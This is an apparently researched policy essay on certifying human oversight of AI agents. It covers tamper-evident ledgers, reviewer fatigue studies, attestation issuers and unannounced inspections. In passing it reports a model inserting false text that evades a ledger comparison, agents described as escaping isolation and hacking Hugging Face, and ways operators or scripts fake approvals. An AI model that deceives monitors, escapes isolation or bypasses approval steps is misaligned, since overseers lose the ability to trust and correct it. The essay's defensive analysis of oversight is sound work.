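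Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log the software wrote about itself. Overhead is probably not the main reason, since the ledger system needed only about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each record format. The ledger, as stored, took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

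### When the operator is the one lying

The ledger can also record false information. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger's record of the conversation contained the false result too. But the ledger had separately recorded how each test program ended, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An auditor of emails could similarly compare what the agent was told about a delivery with what the gateway did.

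Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to insert false text that the ledger wouldn't expose. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, each time by reusing genuine sentences from the record. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but flagged two of 21 honest records from one harness.

A larger weakness for certification is that the experiment treats the harness as untrusted but assumes that the operator is honest. The operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it to agree with anything. An issuer of oversight attestations has to allow for this, since the operator is the party asking for the attestation.

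The company that supplies the language model keeps its own copy of each exchange, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved these copies for all 708 exchanges in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The copies are a fully independent record, but they cover only what passed between harness and model, and an auditor can use them only if the model company stores and shares them. Operators who run a model on their own machines have no such outside record.

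Nobody supervised the agents in these experiments. Aider and two of the other four harnesses ran with every request for confirmation answered in advance, and all the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes. The results are strong evidence that an outside record can expose false accounts of what an agent did, but they don't show that it can expose a false approval. The comparison doesn't examine the prompts a harness writes, because the ledger has no independent source for them. If a harness falsely added "the user has approved this" to a prompt, the comparison might therefore miss it. To check an approval, an auditor needs a record from the place where the person gave it, such as the authorisation server.

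### What each kind of evidence adds to the email claim

An issuer could combine these kinds of evidence, since each leaves a different way for the law firm's claim to be false.

| Evidence | What it adds | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the claim | Whose key signed the claim, and that the text is unchanged | The signer was mistaken or lying |
| Hash chain over the agent's log, with a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere | Nobody has edited the earlier entries | The agent never recorded an email |
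| Hardware measurement of the mail program | The program with the approval step was loaded | Another program sent the email, or a script gave the approval |
| Mail gateway's log | Which emails passed through the gateway, and to whom | An email left by another route |
| Authorisation server's log | Which account approved which recipient and attachment, and when | Somebody else used the account, or the approver didn't read the email |

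The two outside logs are the strongest evidence for the claim because they contain facts that the agent didn't supply. They are even more useful if the gateway checks for a permission before it delivers an email, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, because it can then block emails that lack one and prevent violations as well as record them. Browsers made Certificate Transparency effective in the same way, by rejecting unlogged certificates.

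*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, using remote attestation from secure hardware to show that such a gateway is running a known, unmodified program. The storage company would then have some evidence that the gateway enforces the rule, without inspecting the law firm's systems. It would still need assurance that all the firm's external email goes through that gateway.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the firm's own IT staff export the gateway's log and its identity team exports the server's. Both teams are independent of the people who run the agent, which protects the firm against a careless or dishonest department. But both answer to the firm's management, which could tell them to change their logs if it wanted to deceive the storage company. People who received the emails would have copies beyond the firm's control, but each would have only their own, and none could tell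 which emails a person had approved.

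## How much supervision a record of human approval shows

Suppose the law firm's mail gateway log is complete, an outside party keeps the authorisation server's log, and together they show that a named partner approved each external email before it left. The claim "a person approves every external email" would then be true, and an auditor could find it "supported". The storage company would know that a person had made every decision, but not how carefully.

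A reviewer's name in a record is little evidence of how carefully they reviewed the work. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record of how agents produced a piece of software, with an optional field for the people who reviewed the work. In their example, ada@myorg.com is both the person accountable for the work and its reviewer. Her address doesn't show whether she spent an hour or two seconds on the review.

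How carefully a person can review each request depends partly on how much time they have. If the agent asks for 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, a partner who does nothing else has 72 seconds for each. That is long enough to check the recipient's address but not to read an attached contract. Coding agents can ask even more often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of its coding agent Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. One person answering all 720 in an eight-hour day would have 40 seconds for each.

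An auditor would learn little from the number of approvals about whether anyone had read the requests. If four of the 400 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 396 (99%), and one who approves everything without reading it approves all 400 (100%). An auditor who doesn't know how many requests were dangerous can't tell from these rates which reviewer did better.

### How people supervise coding agents

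Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't establish this, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work is better evidence, because it suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

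Many users avoid the approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. A log could truthfully record that the user had authorised each of those commands, even though the user made only one decision, perhaps months earlier.

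Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

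That is a reasonable argument, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. Still, an attestation that counted only approvals would rank someone who approves 400 requests without checking them above someone who watches closely and stops the agent twice.

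### Reviewers put to the test

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns workers into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley analysed how people rely on automation too much or too little. Related research examines automation bias. Recent experiments have measured how much reviewers of AI agents miss.

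Anthropic ran the largest of these studies, with 1,053 paid professional testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, but they are consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention.

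An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. In this experiment, "a program checks every command" would have been a much stronger assurance than "a person approves every command". Anthropic had a stake in the result, since it was making the automated check the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The check had also done worse in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

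People also miss many less obvious faults, though these are harder to compare with a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

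Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took. They were also idle at the keyboard for 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An issuer therefore couldn't measure attention by clicks and keystrokes, because someone reading carefully and someone away from the desk can both produce very few.

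Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that recorded three items added to a shopping basket, when the agent had added only two. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

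Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. A partner who sees only "Send email with attachment 3?" also has too little information to decide well.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues cannot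 rule out that the agents' code improved, which would have justified approving more of it.

As people gained experience, the median time between the agent submitting its code and the review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think longer waits in a queue are a more likely explanation than more thorough reviewing, though the timestamps alone are consistent with either.

### What Article 14 requires

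Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand it, guard against automation bias, and be able to intervene and override it, so a person's presence alone is not enough. This duty has been postponed to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in certain products, and it would probably not cover the law firm's email agent. Article 14 still usefully describes what a claim of supervision ought to mean.

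Article 12 makes logging a separate duty because a log serves to trace what a system did. An operator could record every action while its reviewers lacked the power to stop any of them, and an attentive supervisor could work with a system that keeps poor logs. Janssen argues that a record, even a well-structured one, can be evidence of compliance with Article 14 but does not fulfil the duty by itself.

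Public documents about agents explain how actions are recorded much more often than how they can be stopped. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical guides and other public documents. They found that 37 clearly described records of agents' actions, but only six made clear when a person or rule could stop an action, and only four made clear whether the party checking the result was independent. The timing of a checkpoint matters because one that comes after a payment or a message "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo write. Developers may have controls that they don't publish.

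### Fewer requests and larger batches

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures happen because agents ask too often, and that people would have time to read the requests if agents asked only about actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and another that sends 500. The second reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous request after approving hundreds of harmless ones, even though the second system seems safer because a person sees more of the actions.

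Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of reviews. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If 10,000 actions in a day included 80 irreversible ones, a reviewer working eight hours could spend six minutes on each. The law firm would benefit less, since every external email is irreversible.

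Batches save time only if the items in a batch have something in common. Grouping the firm's 400 emails into 20 batches gives the partner 24 minutes per batch, but that is still only 72 seconds per email if each one needs reading. If all 20 emails in a batch send the same document to known parties in one case, the partner can check the document and the list of recipients once for the whole batch. The attestation should then say that a person approves batches and state the limits of a batch. Permission to run any command beginning with "python" is also a kind of batch, but it is so broad that approving it shows almost nothing about the actions that follow.

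### Planted test cases

A more promising idea is to certify how well the reviewers perform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed that maximum, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

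This would make part of the claim checkable. An issuer could run the test itself, repeat it and publish a number, much as a CA checks control of a domain. Anthropic's experiment also shows that an issuer can plant a dangerous request without putting anything at risk.

The issuer needs more test cases to support a stronger claim. If reviewers catch each planted error independently with probability d, the chance that they catch all n errors is dⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that their true catch rate is higher than d. The table assumes that the issuer plants four errors a day among the firm's 400 requests.

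| Detection rate the issuer wants to exceed | Planted errors needed, with none missed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 29 | 8 |
| 95% | 59 | 15 |
| 99% | 299 | 75 |

If reviewers miss one planted error, the number needed rises from 29 to 46. The issuer could finish sooner by planting errors more often, but reviewers might then come to expect them.

The result also depends heavily on which errors the issuer plants. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants dealt with 75% of the faults in one task and 8% in another. An operator that chose its own test cases could get almost any score it liked, so the issuer would have to choose them, keep them secret and change them regularly. The issuer would also have to count how many harmless requests the reviewers refuse, since someone who refuses everything gets a perfect detection rate.

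Testing may make reviewers more alert. Participants in the same study fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the two. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, planting errors frequently would improve supervision, but the certified rate would no longer apply once the operator stopped.

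A defensible attestation would therefore be narrow. One example would be that in March the firm's reviewers each handled at most 80 emails a day, caught 46 of 50 planted emails with a wrong recipient or attachment, and refused 1% of harmless ones. The storage company could decide whether that was good enough for its files. But the figures would not show whether the reviewers could catch a contract that the agent had summarised wrongly, because nobody had tested for that.

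They also would not cover anything the agents did outside the approval queue, where the operator may not know what is happening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An issuer that had relied on the operator's honest account of that isolation would have certified something false.

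## Who would issue oversight attestations, and who would catch a false one

An issuer that relies on the operator's description of how it supervises its agents can sign a false attestation even when the operator is honest. A reliable issuer needs its own evidence and a reason to act when that evidence shows that supervision is failing. None of the likely issuers in late 2026 clearly has both.

| Possible issuer | What it could see | Who pays it | Why it might look away |
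|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything, including how carefully the approver works | Nobody | The claim brings in business |
| Model developer | What passes between the agent and the model | The operator, for use of the model | Waiting for approvals reduces use |
| Commercial CA | The agent's traffic, if it passes through the CA's product | The operator | It could lose a customer |
| Agent registry | Who controls a domain name, and which version of the agent is registered | The operator or its platform | It wants more registrations |
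| Member of a federation | Its own agents, settings and logs | Nobody | It is certifying itself |
| Auditor | Staff, procedures and a sample of records | Usually the operator | It could lose a client |
| Public institute | Whatever the law or the operator lets it inspect | Taxpayers | It has too few inspectors |

### Self-declarations, passports and registries

Operators already make claims about their own agents. Under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents find and call one another, the operator publishes an Agent Card, a file listing the agent's skills and address. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that these cards can list invented skills or imitate a reputable service. Putting the cards on a blockchain would preserve the operators' claims but, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, would not make them accurate.

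The developer of the agent's model has better evidence than most outsiders because it has its own copies of the exchanges between the agent and the model. Those copies might show that the agent asked for approval and received a "yes", but not who answered.

The commercial CA DigiCert now sells a product for agents. Its *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes an "AI Agent Passport", a signed credential that can include the agent's identity, the operations it may perform and the named person accountable for it. An enforcement point intercepts the agent's traffic, permits or denies its actions, and automatically ends a session if the agent stops meeting the conditions. If DigiCert could examine the resulting records independently of its customer, it would know far more about an agent than a CA knows about a website. But DigiCert describes no check that the accountable person looks at the agent's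 work.

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a directory of named agents in which a registration authority checks each agent before a CA signs its certificate, and again at every renewal. The authority checks the agent's identity, the legal entity behind it and its compliance with the registry's policies, which could in principle require supervision. An agent's name could still lead people to assume more than anyone has checked, because the provider can choose how it ends. One example ends in "hipaa", the acronym of a US health privacy law.

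A later version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), ties every agent to a domain name and relies on domain validation. The agent gets one certificate for its server and another for its version, and an append-only log records each registration and later change. A client that wants the highest level of assurance, Gold, checks the certificates, the domain's DNS records and the log, but none of these shows whether anyone supervises the agent.

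GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs one of the draft's authors, runs a registry of this kind. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* calls the agents in it "verified". According to MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*, MuleSoft's platform for connecting business software uses domain ownership to indicate whether an agent is "trusted and verified". Domain ownership doesn't justify "trusted", and it justifies "verified" only if readers know what was verified. Many web users similarly misread the lock symbol as a sign that a site is trustworthy.

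An auditor or a public inspector could visit the law firm, watch the partner approve emails and interview the staff. The operator usually chooses and pays its auditor, but a root program could collect the fees and assign the auditor itself. A public institute would not need the operator's money, though it would need many more inspectors than an institute that tests a few powerful AI models. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, as saying that US agencies have no unified system for identifying their own agents.

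### A federation of organisations that certify themselves

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) proposes a federation without a central registry or a common root. Each organisation runs its own CA, which may certify only that organisation's agents. Partners exchange their CAs' public keys and reject any certificate that one member issues for another member's agent.

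This rule removes the weakness that let a small Dutch CA issue certificates for Google. In a federation of 100 members, an attacker would have to compromise the law firm's own CA to forge its certificates. If each CA has a 0.5% yearly risk of compromise, the firm's risk stays at 0.5% instead of rising to 39%, the chance that at least one of the 100 CAs is compromised.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack in a simulated federation of eight organisations. Their checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some figures from how the checks work, and AI models judged the outcomes. The checks stopped every attempt to secretly replace an agent's model, all of which succeeded without them. They added about 174 microseconds to a request, which is negligible when a model call takes seconds.

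For a claim about supervision, however, the rule gives signing authority to the wrong party, because only the law firm could sign for its own agent. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's host machine reports which model, tools and instructions are running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with a list signed by the firm's CA. They acknowledge that a compromised host can send a false report without detection. A dishonest firm could do the same. Each organisation also signs its own log. Anyone with the signing key could write a complete false history, and even someone without it could delete the latest entries unnoticed, because nothing records how long the log should be.

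### NIST's tenets for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity and permission. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and asked for comments on what information an agent's identity should include and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. DigiCert lists the NIST centre responsible for the paper among the standards behind its passport, but the paper is not a standard. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

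In August, NIST began a series of blog posts on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. The first post argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them, because shared credentials make it hard to establish who is accountable. Booth and colleagues (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. With good identity management, the storage company would know which agent had written and for whom. That would not settle whether anyone had supervised the agent, who could certify this or what evidence they would need.

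The project that NIST proposed in February also does not cover the storage company's problem, because an agent from an unfamiliar law firm is an external agent from an untrusted source. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project does not aim to manage such agents, although later versions might.

### Who could keep the list of issuers

Somebody would have to decide which issuers to accept. Browser makers could do this for CAs because they made the software that checked certificates for most of the web's users, and a CA they dropped lost most of its market. No company has similar control over the services that agents call.

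Payment networks come closest to filling these roles, at least for purchases, since they stand between buyer and seller and can refuse a transaction. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he points to schemes by Mastercard and Google for proving that a person authorised an agent's purchase. He argues that no single company should vouch for every agent transaction and calls for shared standards. Even with shared standards, somebody would still need the power to expel an issuer that signs false statements.

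The card industry's history also gives reason for caution. According to Shikiar, US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, and the industry moved to chip cards only then, years after the rest of the world. Payment networks also earn more when agents buy more, and they have no control over actions that don't involve a payment, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

For the law firm's emails, a large mail provider would have more leverage. It could refuse to deliver any agent's message that lacked a permission from an authorisation server on its list. A cloud company could refuse to run agents that lacked an accepted attestation. By refusing, both would turn away paying customers, who might move to a competitor or run the agents on their own machines.

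A state could give its list legal force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of companies through which agents would do business, modelled partly on web CAs. The registry would record each company's ownership and its management's public keys, and a counterparty could check an agent's credential in about 100 to 300 milliseconds. That would help an injured party find somebody to sue, but a record of who owns a company doesn't show that anyone supervises its agents. A government can also have its own reasons to protect an issuer, as India's defence of eMudhra showed.

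The most likely result is several lists of accepted issuers, each covering the transactions its keeper controls. If one keeper removed an issuer, that issuer could still operate wherever another keeper accepted it.

### Who loses when the statement is false

DigiNotar's false certificate harmed Google, which owned the domain name in it, so Google had good reason to look for such certificates once public logs made that possible.

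A false oversight attestation usually benefits the operator it names. The law firm wins business with it, may already know that it is false, and has no reason to complain when it appears in a public log. The storage company, the firm's clients and anyone whose details go to the wrong address are at risk, but none of them knows whether a partner approved a particular email.

People outside the firm also can't test the claim that a person read an email before it was sent, because they can't repeat the observation. By contrast, another CA or a researcher can repeat a domain check from elsewhere on the internet and compare the results.

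The web's closest precedent for a false oversight attestation is a privacy seal. TRUSTe's members benefited from seals whose annual reviews had never happened, and the FTC announced its case in 2014, eight years after the earliest missed reviews. By contrast, the DigiNotar attack became public about seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued. Two cases prove little, and Fina's false certificates also went unreported for 18 months. But Cloudflare, whose IP address they named, acted within hours once its staff understood the problem.

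But if a thief obtains an attestation in the law firm's name, the firm has the same interest as Google had, and a public log would help it. Logs can therefore protect operators against impersonation even if they don't reveal operators' own false claims.

### Supervision that stops on day 3

Suppose an outside issuer visits the law firm on day 1, finds a partner approving each external email, and signs an attestation valid until the end of day 30. At the end of day 3, the partner goes on leave. To keep work from stopping, someone in IT connects the partner's approval account to a script that accepts every request. If the agent sends 400 emails a day, 10,800 will go out without human approval before the attestation expires.

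| Who might learn of it | What they could notice | What might stop them reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's IT staff and the partner | The script itself | They would be accusing their employer or themselves |
| The company running the authorisation server | Approvals within a second, at any hour | Nobody is looking, and the firm is a customer |
| Someone who receives a wrong email | The mistake in that email | They don't know about the attestation |
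| The storage company | Odd requests from the agent | It sees only its own dealings with the firm |
| The issuer | Nothing until the next check | It would have to admit that its attestation was false |

Only the issuer can withdraw the attestation, but it may be the last to learn of the problem. An employee who wanted to report the script would have to know that the firm had made the claim, and to whom. The authorisation server might hold clear evidence of the problem for weeks, as DigiNotar's server did.

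Once somebody reports a false attestation, everyone who relies on it has to be told. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a design for communication between agents, a global registry does this. The registry also revokes a credential's descendants, as ACAP's issuer does. In ATI, each organisation keeps its own revocation list. If the law firm were in a federation of eight and one of its seven partners discovered the script on day 10, the other six could go on accepting the firm's agent until somebody told them.

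### Logs, short lives and outside records

A public log would record the attestation on day 1 and nothing on day 3. The log and other public records described in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) would let outsiders check an agent's ownership, version, public key and life-cycle status, but none of these would change when the script took over. GoDaddy's registry revokes an agent's identity certificate whenever the agent's version number changes, according to the company's *Building trust at internet scale*, but a script in the approver's account doesn't change that number. A log would at least show the firm's staff and clients exactly what the firm had claimed, so that anyone who knew the claim was false could contradict it.

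If attestations lasted one day, an issuer that checked again on day 4 could find the script and decline to sign. If the issuer renewed on the firm's word, the firm would receive 27 new false attestations instead of keeping a single old one.

An independent record of the agent's actions covers the hours between checks. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt for each action, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and enters it in a log. For the law firm, the mail service could issue a receipt for every email. An auditor could then count 400 receipts for day 10 and ask the firm for 400 matching approvals. If the firm had switched the approval step off, it would have none to show.

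But the firm would hold the key to its own receipts, so the auditor could read them only with the firm's help. The auditor would also need the access tokens the agent had used to find receipts in the log, and the firm could conceal a token.

Receipts alone would not expose the script, because it produces 400 approvals to match the 400 emails. The issuer would have to check the timing of the approvals or plant test emails with a wrong recipient. If the partner normally catches 90% of planted errors, three misses in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand times (0.1³), so they could be strong evidence that the partner had stopped reviewing requests.

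### Inspections without warning

The firm can't prepare for a check if it doesn't know when the check will come. Suppose that on each day the issuer inspects the firm with probability q, after that day's emails have left, and that an inspection always exposes the script. The script survives all 27 days with probability (1 − q)^27. The mean number of unsupervised days before the issuer withdraws the attestation, or it expires, is

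(1 − (1 − q)^27) / q

| Average time between inspections | Chance of finding the script by day 30 | Mean unsupervised days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 18 |
| 10 days | 94% | 9.4 |
| 7 days | 98% | 6.9 |

If inspectors overlooked the script half the time, the 94% would fall to 75%. Inspection is also expensive. An issuer with 10,000 operators would have to make 1,000 inspections a day to reach each operator every ten days on average. It would probably have to do most of them remotely, by planting test emails and demanding the matching records immediately. It could then visit operators whose results looked suspicious.

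Unannounced tests by someone with access to outside records look like the most promising way to catch the script. They depend on an issuer that wants to find failures, and an issuer funded by operators' fees has little reason to. A strict issuer might even lose customers to a laxer one, unless the keeper of the list enforced a minimum rate of inspection.

### Liability and narrower issuers

Having to pay for a lapse might deter the firm from allowing one. Flanagan suggests that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, since somebody has to pay when, for example, an agent spends more than its user allowed. If the script saves the firm at most $10,000 and inspections have a 60% chance of finding it, a penalty above about $16,700 (10,000 / 0.6) removes the expected gain. TRUSTe's penalty was far smaller in proportion, at less than $200 for each missed review.

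Compensation for damage is a weaker deterrent, because the injured party has to trace the damage to the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a leak of private data may be hard to attribute to a particular agent. If one of the 10,800 emails revealed a client's plans to a competitor, the client might never learn how. And if nothing went wrong in the 27 days, nobody would have a loss to claim. A contract could avoid both problems by making the firm pay for the lapse whether or not anyone proves damage. The issuer would have more reason to inspect if it had to share that cost.

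Restricting each issuer to one profession might work better than following ATI's rule, which would not help because it would allow only the law firm to certify the law firm. A bar association that could certify only law firms would understand the work and could discipline a lawyer who lied, and a thief who stole its signing key could not forge attestations for hospitals. But the association would also depend on its members' fees and might prefer to avoid a scandal.

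### What the records would reveal

Whoever kept an outside record of the law firm's emails would see who the firm writes to and when, which could itself be confidential. A more complete record would better settle the email claim but would also expose more of this information.

Encryption hides only part of this. In *Notarized Agents*, the unencrypted part of each receipt includes a hash of the agent's access token and an identifier for the service that signed the receipt. Anyone who can read the log could group the receipts by token and see that the same agent had contacted, say, a cancer clinic and then an employment lawyer. Changing tokens often would make people harder to track, but would also make it harder for an auditor to collect a full set of receipts.

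ATI's log stores hashes instead of the details of agents' requests, but Nguyen and Husain warn that it can still expose relationships between organisations and patterns of communication. Hashes also give little protection when there are few possible requests. If someone knew the format and suspected that an agent had asked for the record of one of 30,000 students, they could hash every possible request and look for a match.

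Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities, which could reveal a disability, a medical condition or a search for affordable housing. A service often needs to know only that an agent has authority for an action, and it can establish this without learning who gave that authority. The storage company could receive proof that an authorised person at the law firm had approved a request, and only the auditor, who is bound to confidentiality, would see the partner's name.

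### Limiting the actions instead

The storage company could also limit what any agent can do to its files instead of relying on an attestation. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends checking an agent's evidence when there is any. For consequential actions, it also recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

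Many agents may show no evidence. Loosemore points out that an agent working in its user's own browser can send a service the same cookies and account details as the user. A rule that agents must carry an attestation would therefore bind only those that identified themselves, and could encourage operators to stop identifying their agents. Limits apply whether or not the service knows it is dealing with an agent, and even when an attacker has hijacked an agent whose attestation is true.

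The storage company might keep deleted files for 30 days, release no more than 20 files a day to any one account, and ask a partner at the law firm to confirm the release of sensitive files. It could enforce the retention period and the daily limit without knowing how the firm works.

In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, a fixed rule against changing another organisation's records raised the share of such attempts stopped from 16% to 71%. A rule against processing the same transaction twice raised the share of repeats stopped from 15% to 75%. The rules missed some attempts because each recognised only certain calls. Some models, for example, left out the transaction number that the software used to recognise a repeat. A service could close that gap by refusing any change without a transaction number.

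Limits reduce damage more often than they prevent it. With a cap of 20 files a day, a hijacked agent could still take 540 files in 27 days, and the storage company could not recall them. Asking for fresh confirmation brings back the problem of tired reviewers, and an agent that controls its user's phone might give that confirmation itself. Rules for single actions also don't limit the number of requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them, although people, not autonomous agents, initiated those objections.

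Limits also protect only those who can set them. The storage company can restrict what the agent does with its files, but the law firm's clients can't restrict what the agent emails about them. The clients could still use an attestation that somebody reads those emails before they are sent, provided the issuer had checked.
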